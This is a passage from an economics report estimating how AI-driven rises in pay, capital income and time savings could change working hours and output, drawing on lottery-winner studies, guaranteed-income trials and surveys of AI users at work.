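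Researchers at the IFS, a British institute, estimate a median Marshallian elasticity of 0.18 for hours, which looks like direct evidence that people work more when their pay rises. It may not be evidence about what happens when everyone's pay rises. The Marshallian elasticity holds other income constant, and for many workers that includes a partner's earnings. In Rogerson and Violante's general formula, σ has less influence when wages are a smaller share of income:

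*elasticity = (1 − σ × wage share) / (1/φ + σ × wage share)*

With σ at 1.75, the elasticity is positive for anyone whose own wage provides less than 57 percent of household income, so such a person might well work more after a personal raise. But if AI doubled both partners' pay, the household would respond as if all its income were wages, and hours would fall by 13 percent. The IFS researchers also reject the preferences that would keep hours constant in the long run.

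A large change in pay may affect hours more than these studies suggest. Renegotiating hours or changing jobs is a nuisance, and when φ is 0.5, the benefit of choosing new hours after a 10 percent raise is worth only a few tenths of a percent of consumption, so many people won't bother. The benefit grows roughly with the square of the wage change, so many more people would respond if their pay doubled.

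Many jobs also offer a standard week or nothing. People in these jobs can't vary their weekly hours, but total hours can still change a great deal as people enter and leave work. Young workers complicate the estimates further, because they work partly for the experience that will raise their pay later. If researchers ignore this, a young person who works long hours at a low wage seems indifferent to pay. Keane and Rogerson (2011) argue in *Reconciling Micro and Macro Labor Supply Elasticities* that older studies left out several such features, and that total hours may be quite responsive to pay.

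### What fewer hours cost in output

Firms that compete for workers hire until the last hour adds as much to output as it costs in pay. Losing 1 percent of hours therefore loses output worth about 1 percent of the wage bill:

*% fall in output ≈ labour share × % fall in hours*

This holds as long as the amount of capital stays the same and the lost hours are paid the average wage. If surgeons and engineers cut back the most, output falls by more, because each hour they work makes up more of the wage bill.

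If people gradually reduce their hours by 20 percent over ten years, annual growth falls by the amounts in the table. The third column allows for the response of investment, using Solow's growth model with depreciation of 5 percent and normal growth of 2 percent.

| Labour share | Loss of annual growth over the ten years, capital fixed | The same, if capital adjusts | Time for half of the remaining adjustment |
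|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3 points | 1.5 points | 16 years |
| 45% | 1.0 points | 1.2 points | 22 years |
| 5% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | 200 years |

Firms also invest less when hours fall, because a machine earns less with fewer people to operate it, and this adds to the loss of output. In Solow's model, capital and output eventually fall by the same 20 percent as hours. With a labour share of 60 percent, the fall in capital takes another quarter of a percentage point a year off growth in the second decade. The loss would come sooner if investors moved money quickly between countries.

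When people do only 5 percent of the work, by value, the further loss happens so slowly that it hardly matters. If machines can replace people completely, as in Restrepo's model, it never happens, because capital can then be productive without workers.

The labour share is already drifting down. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure was 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025 (Fortune, 2026) and 52.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (GDN Online), and it has since fallen to 52.7 percent. At about one point a year, a fall as large as the one from 60 to 45 percent would take around 14 years, so for now hours matter a great deal for GDP.

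Changes in working hours matter most if AI leaves some tasks that only people can do. In the earlier example where half of all tasks become free, output quadruples if all the workers released from those tasks move to the remaining ones, triples if half of them do, and doubles if they all stop working.

Output per hour quadruples in that economy, and so does the wage. With a ν of 0.2, people would choose to work 24 percent less, and output would roughly triple. For hours to halve voluntarily, the Marshallian elasticity would have to be −0.5, which requires a σ of 4 if φ is 0.5. If output only doubled, a more likely explanation than choice would be that the released workers could not do the remaining jobs or could not get them.

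### When capital income replaces wages

Broad automation has a different effect, because people then receive more of their income as owners. Rogerson and Violante rearrange the hours condition in a way that helps here. With σ at 1 and no taxes, it becomes:

*H^(1 + 1/φ) = (labour share ÷ consumption's share of output) ÷ χ*

Some macroeconomic models assume preferences that were chosen to keep hours constant as pay rises. Economists use a version with taxes to explain why Europeans work less than Americans, and they hold the labour share constant. A falling labour share acts much like a rising tax on work, because people get more of their income whether they work or not. Hours then fall even under these preferences.

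The next table assumes an initial labour share of 60 percent, a φ of 0.5, and no change in consumption's share of output. The last column compares output with what it would be if people had the same machines but still worked their old hours.

| Labour share falls to | Change in hours | Effect on output, capital fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | −9% | −4% |
| 30% | −21% | −7% |
| 20% | −31% | −7% |
| 5% | −56% | −4% |

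Hours fall most when output barely depends on them any more, so the output loss never gets much above 7 percent. The first row matches the labour share in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030. A loss of 4 percent would be noticeable but would leave most of that gain.

The losses are larger if σ is above 1, because people then also work less as they get richer overall. With σ at 1.75, a labour share of 20 percent and consumption at ten times today's level, hours would fall by 61 percent, leaving output 17 percent lower than if hours had not changed. This loss is large, but small compared with a tenfold rise.

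Two features of the real economy would probably make hours fall less than the formula implies. First, capital income goes disproportionately to people who are already rich, whereas the formula treats the country as one household that owns everything. Second, while companies are still building data centres and power stations, more of output goes into investment and less into consumption. If consumption's share of output dropped from 80 to 70 percent, the formula implies that people would work 4.5 percent more. Boppart and Krusell find a similar pattern in one version of their model, and suggest that it helps explain the long hours in France and Germany after the Second World War, when both countries were short of capital. With AI, hours could likewise hold up during the construction boom and fall only once people begin to consume the proceeds.

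### Hours in the first years after a productivity gain

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, put the same hours condition into a model of how firms adopt AI, with φ set to 0.5 and σ to 0.6. AI makes computing 50 percent more efficient, which saves labour on existing products, and it also makes new products easier to start. But firms need time to find customers for a larger volume of their existing products, and close only about a fifth of the gap each year.

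If the whole gain arrives at once, hours fall by 4.6 percent. Firms need less labour for the same sales, so pay drops by 9 percent, and people work fewer hours because of the lower pay, not because they want more leisure. Total hours recover after about three years as firms expand and new products appear. When Esposito and Zhang let firms expand immediately, hours fall by less than 0.1 percent.

If the gain instead spreads over seven years, hours fall by at most 0.23 percent and return to their starting level just before the seventh year. A dip that small would be hard to detect. Esposito and Zhang looked for a dip in data on jobs gained and lost up to early 2026, and found no clear difference between industries more and less exposed to language models. They take this as evidence against a sudden gain, but acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had not affected employment.

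The long-run result depends on the income effect. These are the changes after 15 years in the version where firms expand immediately:

| σ | Real wage | Consumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no income effect) | +4.7% | +9.0% | +2.3% |
| 0.6 | +4.4% | +6.5% | +0.3% |
| 1 | +4.3% | +5.5% | −0.6% |

Hours fall in the bottom row, even though σ is 1, because consumption rises by more than wages. Households in the model own the firms, so they spend the profits as well as their pay.

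In the main case, simulated consumption is only 6.5 percent higher after 15 years, so these results are a better guide to the next few years than to an economy several times richer. Esposito and Zhang's σ of 0.6, which is based partly on how lottery winners change their working hours, is also harder to defend over longer periods. If people lived on their wages and σ had been 0.6 all along, 150 years of wage growth at 2 percent a year would have raised hours by nearly 60 percent. Hours in fact roughly halved, and a σ of 1.75 would have produced a 45 percent fall.

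## What people have done when they became richer

People have worked less as they grew richer, but their hours have fallen much less than John Maynard Keynes expected. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) predicted that people in advanced countries would be four to eight times better off within a century. He thought they could share the little work that remained in three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week, and would do even that much largely because most people need some work to be contented.

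Keynes's prediction about income was good. Real income per person in Britain and the United States is already within his range, with four years to go. His prediction about hours looks badly wrong for people with jobs, who work about 35 hours a week in rich countries, but it looks better for the population as a whole. *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, 2016) collected surveys from around 2005 in which the average adult in France, Italy, Spain or Belgium, counting students, pensioners and everyone else without a job, worked only about 16 hours a week. Keynes imagined a short working day for everybody, but people have taken much of the reduction as extra years of education and retirement.

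Americans have reduced their working hours less. Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis estimate that people aged 14 and over worked 27.7 hours a week in 1900 and 23.0 in 2005. Output per hour rose roughly eightfold, so hours fell by about 6 percent each time it doubled. Less paid work did not always mean more free time, since some teenagers went to school instead. After allowing for school and housework, Ramey and Francis find that leisure grew by only four or five hours a week over the century.

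The rise in women's paid work, which kept average American hours steady after the war, may have hidden an income effect that will show up later. Boppart and Krusell, with Jonna Olsson, built a model in which higher pay reduces hours, and it fits American hours since 1960 well. To get this fit, they had to assume that paid work was about 5.5 times as burdensome for women in the 1960s as it is now. That number stands in for everything the model leaves out, such as housework and discrimination. If the burden stops falling while productivity keeps growing, total hours in the model decline, and mothers of young children are the first to leave work.

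### Hours in poor and rich countries

Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos gathered household surveys from 80 countries and focused on the 48 with the most comparable data. They counted all work that contributes to GDP, including unpaid work on a family farm, but left out housework and child care, which they measured separately in fewer countries.

| Weekly hours, except where stated | Poorest third of countries | Middle third | Richest third |
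|---|---|---|---|
| Work per adult | 28.5 | 22.2 | 18.9 |
| Share of adults in work | 75.3% | 53.7% | 54.9% |
| Work per employed person | 38.4 | 41.2 | 34.5 |
| Work per adult aged 55 and over | 21.8 | 12.3 | 7.6 |
| Housework, child care, shopping, and fetching water and firewood | 25.3 | 25.8 | 18.2 |

Across countries, hours per adult are about 10 percent lower when output per hour is twice as high. The pattern holds for men and women and at every level of education. It is much weaker for younger adults in countries that are already fairly rich. Adults under 55 work 4.5 hours less in middle-income countries than in poor ones, but only another 0.8 hours less in rich countries.

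Poor countries also have lower taxes and fewer pensions, which could explain some of the difference in hours. In *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, Bick and colleagues put taxes, transfers and income effects into one model and conclude that income effects matter most. Their survey data support this. When they compare individual workers and hold wages constant, a country's productivity no longer makes a significant difference to hours.

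Within the richest countries, however, hours worked are flat or rise with the hourly wage. Well-paid Americans, for example, tend to work longer than badly paid ones. But ambitious people may both work longer and earn more per hour, so this pattern does not show that a general pay rise would lengthen the working week. For the same reason, comparisons between people are a poor way to measure the income effect.

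### Lottery winners in Sweden and the United States

Lottery prizes go to people by chance and make them richer without changing their hourly wage, so economists use them to estimate the marginal propensity to earn. This is the change in earnings when someone receives one more dollar of unearned income. A value of −0.1 means that people earn 10 cents less for each extra dollar.

*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) followed about 200,000 Swedish lottery players aged 21 to 64. People who buy more tickets tend to win more, so the researchers compared only players who had the same chances. In one lottery, they matched each big winner with up to 100 players of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets that month and did not win. In another, contestants drew their prizes from a stack of tickets on morning television.

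Each year, winners earned less before tax by about 1.1 percent of the prize, and the effect lasted more than ten years. A prize of 1 million kronor, or about $140,000, reduced earnings by 5.5 percent and the working week by 1.3 hours, or 4 percent. Shorter hours accounted for about four fifths of the fall in wage earnings, and lower hourly pay for most of the rest. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that lifetime earnings fall by 17 percent of the prize for someone who wins at 20 and by 4 percent for someone who wins at 60. An earlier version of their paper gave an average of 11 percent.

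Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, studied 90,731 Americans of working age who won at least $30,000 in a lottery. Tax records do not include how many tickets people bought, so the researchers compared winners with people who won in later years. The two groups' earnings moved in parallel until the first group won. Winners' earnings then fell by about 10 percent, and roughly half of that fall came from people who stopped working. For every $100 of winnings after tax, households earned about $2.30 less a year. Golosov and colleagues estimate that each extra dollar of unearned income in a year reduces earnings by 52 cents on average, ranging from 31 cents in the lowest-income quarter of households to 67 cents in the highest.

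### Why the estimates are so far apart

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers convert a lump sum into annual income. Golosov and colleagues assume that winners spread the money evenly until they are 80 and earn interest on what is left:

*annual income = prize × (r ÷ (1 + r)) ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))*

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of yearly payments. At 2.5 percent interest, $100 gives a 44-year-old about $4.10 a year. If that person then earns $2.30 less a year, the propensity is about −0.56, close to the published average. At 10 percent interest, the same $100 would provide $9.40 a year, and the propensity would be less than half as large. Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote used a 10 percent rate and winnings before tax in a 2001 study of Massachusetts winners, which is largely why they found only −0.11. Using the same rate and pre-tax winnings, Golosov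 and colleagues get −0.13 from their own data.

Cesarini and colleagues instead add up the earnings winners give up over the rest of their lives. The average winner was 48.6 years old and gave up 0.576 kronor of after-tax income a year for each 100 kronor won. Over the 16.4 years until retirement at 65, that comes to 9.4 kronor, or a propensity of −0.09. The American method would give about −0.13 for the same people, because it leaves out retirement, when winners still have prize money but no earnings to reduce.

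Taxes and spouses make a larger difference. Golosov and colleagues line up the two countries on four measures, using the Swedish model's results for someone who wins at 30:

| Earnings measure | Interest rate | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's earnings after tax | 1.5% | −0.14 | −0.41 |
| Winner's earnings before tax | 1.5% | −0.28 | −0.49 |
| Winner's earnings before tax | 2.5% | −0.27 | −0.43 |
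| Household's earnings before tax | 2.5% | −0.33 | −0.52 |

The usual comparison of −0.1 with −0.5 therefore pairs an after-tax Swedish figure with a pre-tax American one. When both are measured on the same basis, the Swedish response is a little under two thirds of the American one. Nobody has fully explained the remaining difference. The Swedish study has the better design because each player's chances of winning were known.

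American households that won less than $300,000 reduced their earnings by more than $5.50 a year for every $100 won, while those that won over $1 million reduced theirs by less than $1. If a 44-year-old spreads $100 over a lifetime, it provides only about $4.10 a year, so the smaller winners would be giving up more pay each year than the prize replaced. They probably spent at least some of the money faster than Golosov and colleagues assume, in which case the true propensity would be closer to zero than −0.5.

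### Guaranteed-income trials

In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) randomly chose 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and paid 2,000 others $50 a month. They report that those who got the larger payment earned about $2,000 a year less from other sources. In the first published estimates, as summarised by the Digital Government Hub, labour force participation was about 2 percentage points lower and people worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours less a week. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. Time spent on leisure rose the most, and the study found little sign that people studied more or found better jobs. Participants reported higher well-being in the first year but not afterwards.

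The two payments differed by $11,400 a year. If people treated the money as ordinary income while it lasted, a $2,000 fall in other income implies a propensity of about −0.18. Spread over 40 years, the money would have been worth only about $1,300 a year, less than the income they gave up, so they did not plan that far ahead or could not afford to. The sample was also unusual in that 58 percent had a job and 32 percent had a disability, according to Pathways to Work, a US government database.

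In a German trial, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen and the research institute DIW Berlin paid 122 people €1,200 a month from 2021 to 2024. The recipients were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had middle incomes. They went on working about 40 hours a week, the same as the control group, and reported being more satisfied with their lives. The trial was too small to prove that people do not work less when they receive a basic income, though supporters often cite it as proof. If weekly hours typically vary by about 10 hours from person to person, the margin of error with 122 recipients is nearly two hours in either direction, so the trial could have missed a reduction as large as the one found in Texas and Illinois.

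Small samples also limit the most comprehensive review. The American Enterprise Institute's *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) counts 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised trials with results on employment, payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points on average, but only four of those trials paid 500 people or more. Payments could raise employment by covering child care or a car repair, for instance. However, the share of people in work does not show whether they work shorter weeks.

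### Better things to do with free time

*Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2021), by Mark Aguiar and colleagues, found that better computer games led young men to work less. Since 2000, American men aged 21 to 30 had reduced their working hours more than older men had, and time-use diaries showed them spending much more time on video games and other computer entertainment.

Men who lose their jobs also play more games, so increased gaming could be a result of working less rather than a cause. To separate the two effects, Aguiar and his colleagues first estimated how people divide up extra free time in general. When young men have 1 percent more leisure, they spend over 2 percent more time on computer entertainment. Their gaming had grown by more than their extra leisure could explain, and the researchers attributed the excess to better games. They calculate that the improvement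 in games since 2004 reduced young men's working hours by 1.5 to 3 percent, which is 38 to 79 percent of the difference between the decline in their hours and the decline in older men's.

The estimate assumes that nothing else, such as friends starting to play, made gaming more popular. The effect is also modest for a technology that changed the way many young men spend their evenings. But AI could improve entertainment for every age group.

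### From a few winners to a whole economy

A lottery win makes someone richer relative to their neighbours, whereas AI could make the neighbours richer too. Keynes distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what others have from the desire to be superior, which "may indeed be insatiable". If people want a house in the best street, they have to keep up with everyone else's income, so a general rise in income will reduce working hours by less than a lottery win does.

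Other differences work in the opposite direction. An individual winner who wants a four-day week may have to change jobs to get one, but a country can change the standard week through laws and union agreements. Free time is also worth more when friends and family have it too. Habits and retirement rules adjust slowly. In Sweden, where most people retire at 65, winning had no clear effect on retirement within five years. American winners aged 62 to 64 were about 5 percentage points more likely to leave work for each $100,000 they won. The three-year trials are an even weaker guide to the effects of a permanent income, because few people would give up a career for payments that will soon end.

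In a rare example of a payment to everyone, Alaska has given its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a person. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found no fall in employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that residents spent the money locally and so created jobs. The dividend is too small for us to learn much from it about the effects of an income that people could live on.

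AI might not enrich many people. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect most of the gains to go to a small group unless governments redistribute them. Ownership of shares in American companies is already extremely concentrated, with a Gini coefficient above 0.9, where 1 means one person owns everything. Concentrated gains may also help explain why working hours haven't fallen as far as Keynes predicted. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then.

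High taxes reduce the income people give up when they work less, so GDP falls by more than their take-home pay. For every 100 kronor won, Swedish lottery winners' after-tax income from work fell by 0.58 kronor a year, while their employers' total spending on their labour fell by 1.41 kronor. If that spending reflects what the work was worth, output fell by nearly two and a half times as much as the winners' take-home pay.

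### What doubling people's income would do

The lottery results can be converted into predictions with the condition for choosing hours from the previous section. For someone who lives on wages, it implies:

*marginal propensity to earn = −φσ ÷ (1 + φσ)*

If φ is 0.5, the after-tax propensity of −0.42 for American households implies a σ of about 1.4, which means people would work less as their pay rose. The highest σ that Esposito and Zhang try is 1, which gives a propensity of only −0.33, so their range does not include the American estimate.

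With the same φ, the Swedish propensity of −0.14 would imply a σ of 0.34, and people would work 22 percent more if their pay doubled, which is hard to believe given the historical record. Cesarini and colleagues estimate a φ of 0.15, which raises σ to 1.1 and leaves hours almost unchanged when pay doubles. The table uses their φ for Sweden and 0.5 for the United States. The last column shows the case where people receive an unearned income equal to their present pay and their wage stays the same.

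| Evidence | Hours if pay or output per hour doubles | Hours if people receive their present pay again as unearned income |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish lotteries (Cesarini and colleagues) | −1% | −10% |
| American lotteries (Golosov and colleagues) | −8% | −31% |
| United States, 1900–2005 | −6% | no estimate |
| Poor and rich countries (Bick and colleagues) | −10% | no estimate |
| Long-run trend (Boppart and Krusell) | −13% | no estimate |

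A reasonable estimate is that hours fall by between zero and 15 percent when pay doubles. The upper end allows for a lower φ in the United States, since a value of 0.3 would increase the fall shown in the table from 8 percent to 15. The historical and cross-country figures deserve more weight here than those from lotteries because they include changes in standard working weeks, pensions and what people regard as a normal life.

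The range for unearned income, 10 to 31 percent, is much less certain. The median American winner gained only about $1,900 a year, so predicting the effect of a second full income requires extrapolating far beyond most of the data. The very large increases in income in the historical record took generations, so they are little guide to the effects of a sudden rise.

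## Where the time saved by AI at work goes

AI can let people finish the same work sooner, which gives them free time without making them richer. The effect on output depends on what they do with that time.

Take an employee who works 40 hours a week and now needs only 38 for the same work:

| What the employee does with the two hours | Output | Recorded hours | Output per recorded hour |
|---|---|---|---|
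| Produces more of the same | +5.3% | no change | +5.3% |
| Goes home earlier | no change | −5% | +5.3% |
| Takes longer breaks or works more slowly | no change | no change | no change |
| Does different tasks | depends on what the tasks are worth | no change | changes with output |

When employees use the time AI saves to go home earlier, measured productivity rises but GDP does not. Longer breaks, which economists call on-the-job leisure, don't raise measured productivity either, because they still count as hours worked. Some early departures are also counted as work, since records for salaried employees often show their contracted hours rather than when they left.

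### A survey of Korean workers

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of on-the-job leisure. Suh and Oh, two economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers between 19 May and 17 June 2025. Respondents reported the hours they worked, excluding breaks and idle time. They picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation and estimated how generative AI had changed the time each one took. They also estimated their output on each task relative to a baseline of 100 before they used AI.

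In the week before the survey, 37.4 percent of workers had used AI for their job. AI reduced these users' working time by 3.8 percent on average, or 1.4 percent across all workers. About half of the users saved almost no time, while a few saved more than 20 percent. Problem-solving and data analysis took 11.8 percent less time, but 10 of the 156 tasks took longer, including some involving customer complaints.

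AI users who saved more time did not report larger increases in output (the correlation was 0.008). The share of users' work time spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the gains from AI mainly as leisure.

Their own figures support a weaker claim. The time saved was 3.8 percent of active working time, while leisure rose by 1.3 points as a share of all time at work. The rise in leisure is therefore about a third of the time saved, or perhaps two fifths if both are measured against all time at work. More than half of the saved time probably went to something else.

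The correlation does not show whether output rose, since it could be zero even if average output had gone up by 10 percent. The survey questions may also have lowered the correlation. Suppose AI makes two people equally fast at writing reports. One writes as many as before, and tells the survey that AI saved time but added no output. The other fills the time with more reports, and tells the survey that AI added output but saved no time. Across these two people, a larger reported time saving goes with less extra output, even though the second person turned the whole gain into output.

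Users also had to guess, because few people know their output to within a few percent, and random errors bring a correlation closer to zero. Of the users, 36.1 percent said that their output had fallen, and many of them explained that they were not yet used to the tools. Still, among users with the same change in output, those who saved more time were more satisfied with their work, as we would expect if some of the saved time made their day easier.

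### How much time people say they save

In a quarterly US survey, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask people who used AI for work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it. According to their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the time saved rose from 1.4 percent of all work hours in late 2024 to 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

Most of that increase came from new users. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that in late 2024, 27 percent of workers had used AI for their job in the past week. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the share at 39.2 percent by the second quarter of 2026. These figures imply that the average user's saving rose from about 5.2 percent of their hours to 5.5 percent. Experienced users' savings may have risen more, since newcomers probably save less. In business and financial occupations,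 the saving across all workers rose from 1.5 to 3.2 percent in a year.

A government survey from March 2026 had similar results. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 31 percent of workers who used AI in the previous week saved one to two hours and 15 percent saved more than four. Another 10 percent saved no time, and 3 percent needed extra time.

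Europeans report larger savings. Economists at the European Central Bank found that the median user in the euro area saved three hours a week in 2026, or 7.7 percent of working time, according to the Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). Only about half of all workers both used AI and saved time with it, so the economists put the saving for the whole economy at about 3.8 percent. The mean may be higher, because a few people report very large savings, which have little effect on the median. People who use AI to write or debug code save almost eight hours a week, but they are only 8 percent of workers.

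These surveys measure the time saved by chatbots better than the time saved by AI agents, which carry out longer jobs with little supervision. The highest answer in the American survey is "more than 4" hours, so an agent that saves someone two days a week is recorded the same way as a chatbot that saves five hours. The question also covers only time saved on the same amount of work, which leaves out jobs nobody would have attempted without an agent.

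None of the published averages separates the time saved by agents from the time saved by chatbots, although firms clearly differ in how far they have moved from chatbots to agents. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the tenth of firms that use AI most heavily generate 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as typical firms, and have gone further in connecting agents to their own tools and data. Yet the American figure for hours saved hardly changed between the first and second quarters of 2026. Either agents had not yet saved most workers much time, or the survey could not detect the savings.

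### Danish users and their recorded hours

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) check what workers say against official records. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as software development, teaching and accounting. They linked the answers to monthly records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

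By December 2024, using chatbots had not measurably changed people's earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent. Earnings had not changed even among people who said they saved over an hour a day. The 2025 version of Humlum and Vestergaard's paper put the average time saving at 3 percent. If users had cut their recorded hours by that much, the study would have detected it, but it could have missed a cut half that size. The records cannot show whether people took more breaks.

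Humlum and Vestergaard also asked users what they did with the time they saved. About 85 percent moved some of it to other tasks and 30 percent put some back into the same task, while fewer than 10 percent took extra breaks or leisure. The Korean result looks very different, but it isn't directly comparable because it measures amounts of time rather than numbers of people. Someone who mostly moves on to other work but also takes a slightly longer lunch may mention only the work. People may also be reluctant to report extra breaks in a survey linked to official records.

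Some of the new tasks would not raise output much. Of those that involve AI, 35 percent consist of checking what it produces or making sure that people use it properly. Teachers, for example, now spend time detecting homework that students wrote with AI, and 10 percent of teachers who have never used a chatbot report extra work because of AI. Another 26 percent of the tasks involving AI consist of fitting it into the workplace, which may raise output later, as in the productivity J-curve.

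The records do show that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have switched occupation, and those who switched tended to move into better-paid work. Saved time could eventually raise output this way if AI helps people learn more valuable jobs, but too few have switched to affect average earnings.

### Longer hours in exposed occupations

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, find that people work longer when their jobs are more exposed to AI. They use a US government survey in which people record their activities over one day. They compare an occupation a quarter of the way up a ranking of AI exposure with one three quarters of the way up. Between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, weekly working time in the more exposed occupation rose by 3.75 hours relative to the other, and leisure fell by about as much.

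ChatGPT is unlikely to have caused a change of that size within a year. Even in late 2024, AI assisted at most 7 percent of American work hours, or about two and a half hours of the sample's average 35-hour week. The study measures how relevant AI is to an occupation, not whether people use it, so anything else that lengthened hours in office jobs in 2023 could produce the same result. In Denmark, the 11 exposed occupations' share of total hours stayed stable, but payroll records miss unpaid evening work that a diary can capture.

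The longer record, from 2004 to 2023, covers all kinds of AI and is more believable. In it, the same difference in exposure is associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or 1.15 more when Jiang and colleagues compare each occupation only with itself over time. AI could therefore lengthen the working week even if it shortens each task, because employers want more of an employee's time when that time becomes more productive.

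### Who keeps the saved time

Suh and Oh suspect that many Korean workers have fixed output targets, so they can finish early without producing more. They call this an income effect, but a salaried worker with a fixed target doesn't get richer by working faster. A simpler explanation is that such a worker earns nothing extra by producing more.

Pay schemes can therefore matter more than people's taste for leisure. If the employee in the first example has a fixed salary and a fixed target, working time falls by 5 percent and output stays the same. If the employee were paid for each unit and could choose their hours, the faster pace would act like a raise of 5.3 percent. With the ν of 0.2 that fits the historical fall in hours, working time would fall by only 1 percent and output would rise by about 4 percent.

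Employers can change targets once they learn how long the work takes with AI. For now, many workers may be able to hide the time they save because their colleagues do the same tasks without AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American workers about the ten most important tasks in their occupation and found that at least 30 percent of the people who do each task do it without AI. A manager who bases targets on what a typical employee can do will leave the fastest AI users some slack, but that slack shrinks as more of their colleagues adopt AI.

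There are signs that this has begun. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a survey from December 2025. Among workers who neither agreed nor disagreed that AI had made them more productive, an estimated 19 percent faced new and unmanageable expectations, compared with 9 percent of those who felt the largest gains. Only 14 percent of the workers with the largest gains said they had become more likely to ask for a raise. Employers can also watch workers more closely. In a survey published by the European Commission (2025), 37 percent of EU workers said that employers use AI and other tools to monitor working hours.

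Jiang and colleagues find that monitoring is associated with longer hours. After 2020, employees in jobs suited to remote work worked about 2.2 more hours a week if their occupation was more exposed to AI surveillance, again comparing the upper and lower quarters of the ranking. The self-employed, who have no boss to watch them, showed no such pattern. AI also lengthened the working week much less where workers had more bargaining power because employers had trouble keeping staff.

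Firms can also recover the time by employing fewer people. If 20 employees each save two hours a week, they save 40 hours in total, the equivalent of one full-time job. When someone leaves, the firm need not replace them, because the other 19 can cover the work in the time they save. Output per recorded hour then rises by 5.3 percent, although the firm produces no more. GDP rises only if the person who left produces something elsewhere.

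Competition also makes it harder for firms to let staff keep the saved time as leisure. If labour makes up 60 percent of a firm's costs, saving 5 percent of it allows the firm to cut prices by about 3 percent, which rivals whose staff kept the time would struggle to match. So far, however, only 15 percent of European firms that use AI cite lower labour costs as a reason for using it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI not hitting European jobs for now, says ECB* (2026). The firms that invested in AI to cut jobs did cut them. Some firms may still let staff keep part of the time, because an easier day can be a cheaper way to retain good staff than a raise.

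### How much output this could hide

The American survey team estimated in 2025 that savings of 1.6 percent of work hours could raise labour productivity by up to 1.3 percent, according to Quality Digest. At the same ratio, the latest figure, savings of 2.2 percent, would raise it by up to 1.8 percent. The table shows how much of that gain would be lost if people took some of the saved time as leisure at work.

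| Share of saved time taken as leisure at work | Output missing by mid-2026 | Effect on annual growth since late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.2% | 0.05 points |
| One third | 0.6% | 0.2 points |
| All of it | 1.8% | 0.5 points |

The first row uses the Danish share of users who took breaks or leisure as if it were a share of time, and the second is close to the Korean result. On-the-job leisure has therefore probably reduced annual growth by 0.2 points at most. That is large compared with Acemoglu's forecast but small compared with Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points. Even the reduction in the last row would be only a third of Goldman's figure.

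The effect could grow if agents save much more time and employers are slow to respond. Suppose people now spend a tenth of their paid time not working, and this rises to three tenths over ten years. Active work would fall by 22 percent, and with a labour share of 60 percent, annual growth would be about 1.5 percentage points lower during that decade. But employees would be idle for nearly two and a half hours of an eight-hour day, and most managers would notice before long.

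## What happens when AI lowers wages

AI makes an hour of work worth more when it helps people do their jobs, but can make it worth less when it does the jobs without them. In the second case, owners of capital move their money from equipment that people operate to machines that run by themselves. The owners' income rises, but pay falls because workers have less equipment or face more competition for the remaining jobs.

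For someone who owns capital, a lower wage and higher consumption are both reasons to work less. In the earlier condition for choosing hours, with σ at 1 and φ at 0.5, a 10 percent fall in the wage and a 10 percent rise in consumption reduce hours by about 10 percent. With the same σ and φ, someone who lives on wages alone would not change their hours, so how much less people work depends on who owns the capital.

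### Whether wages would fall

Most models of AI predict higher wages on average. Korinek and colleagues explain that in standard models, firms can eventually build as many machines as they want, so the return on capital goes back to normal and workers receive the whole gain. Until then, the owners of capital keep part of the gain. Some groups can lose even when the average rises. In the extreme scenario for 2030, pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 percent lower than it would be without AI, while pay in other occupations is 34 percent higher.

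*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that AI lowers the average wage only if it is a closer substitute for labour than existing estimates suggest. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would raise average wages while reducing labour's share of income. These results are reassuring about the next few years, but estimates of how easily machines replace people are based on machines that needed people to run them. If AI could replace workers completely, the first paper's model would also predict lower wages.

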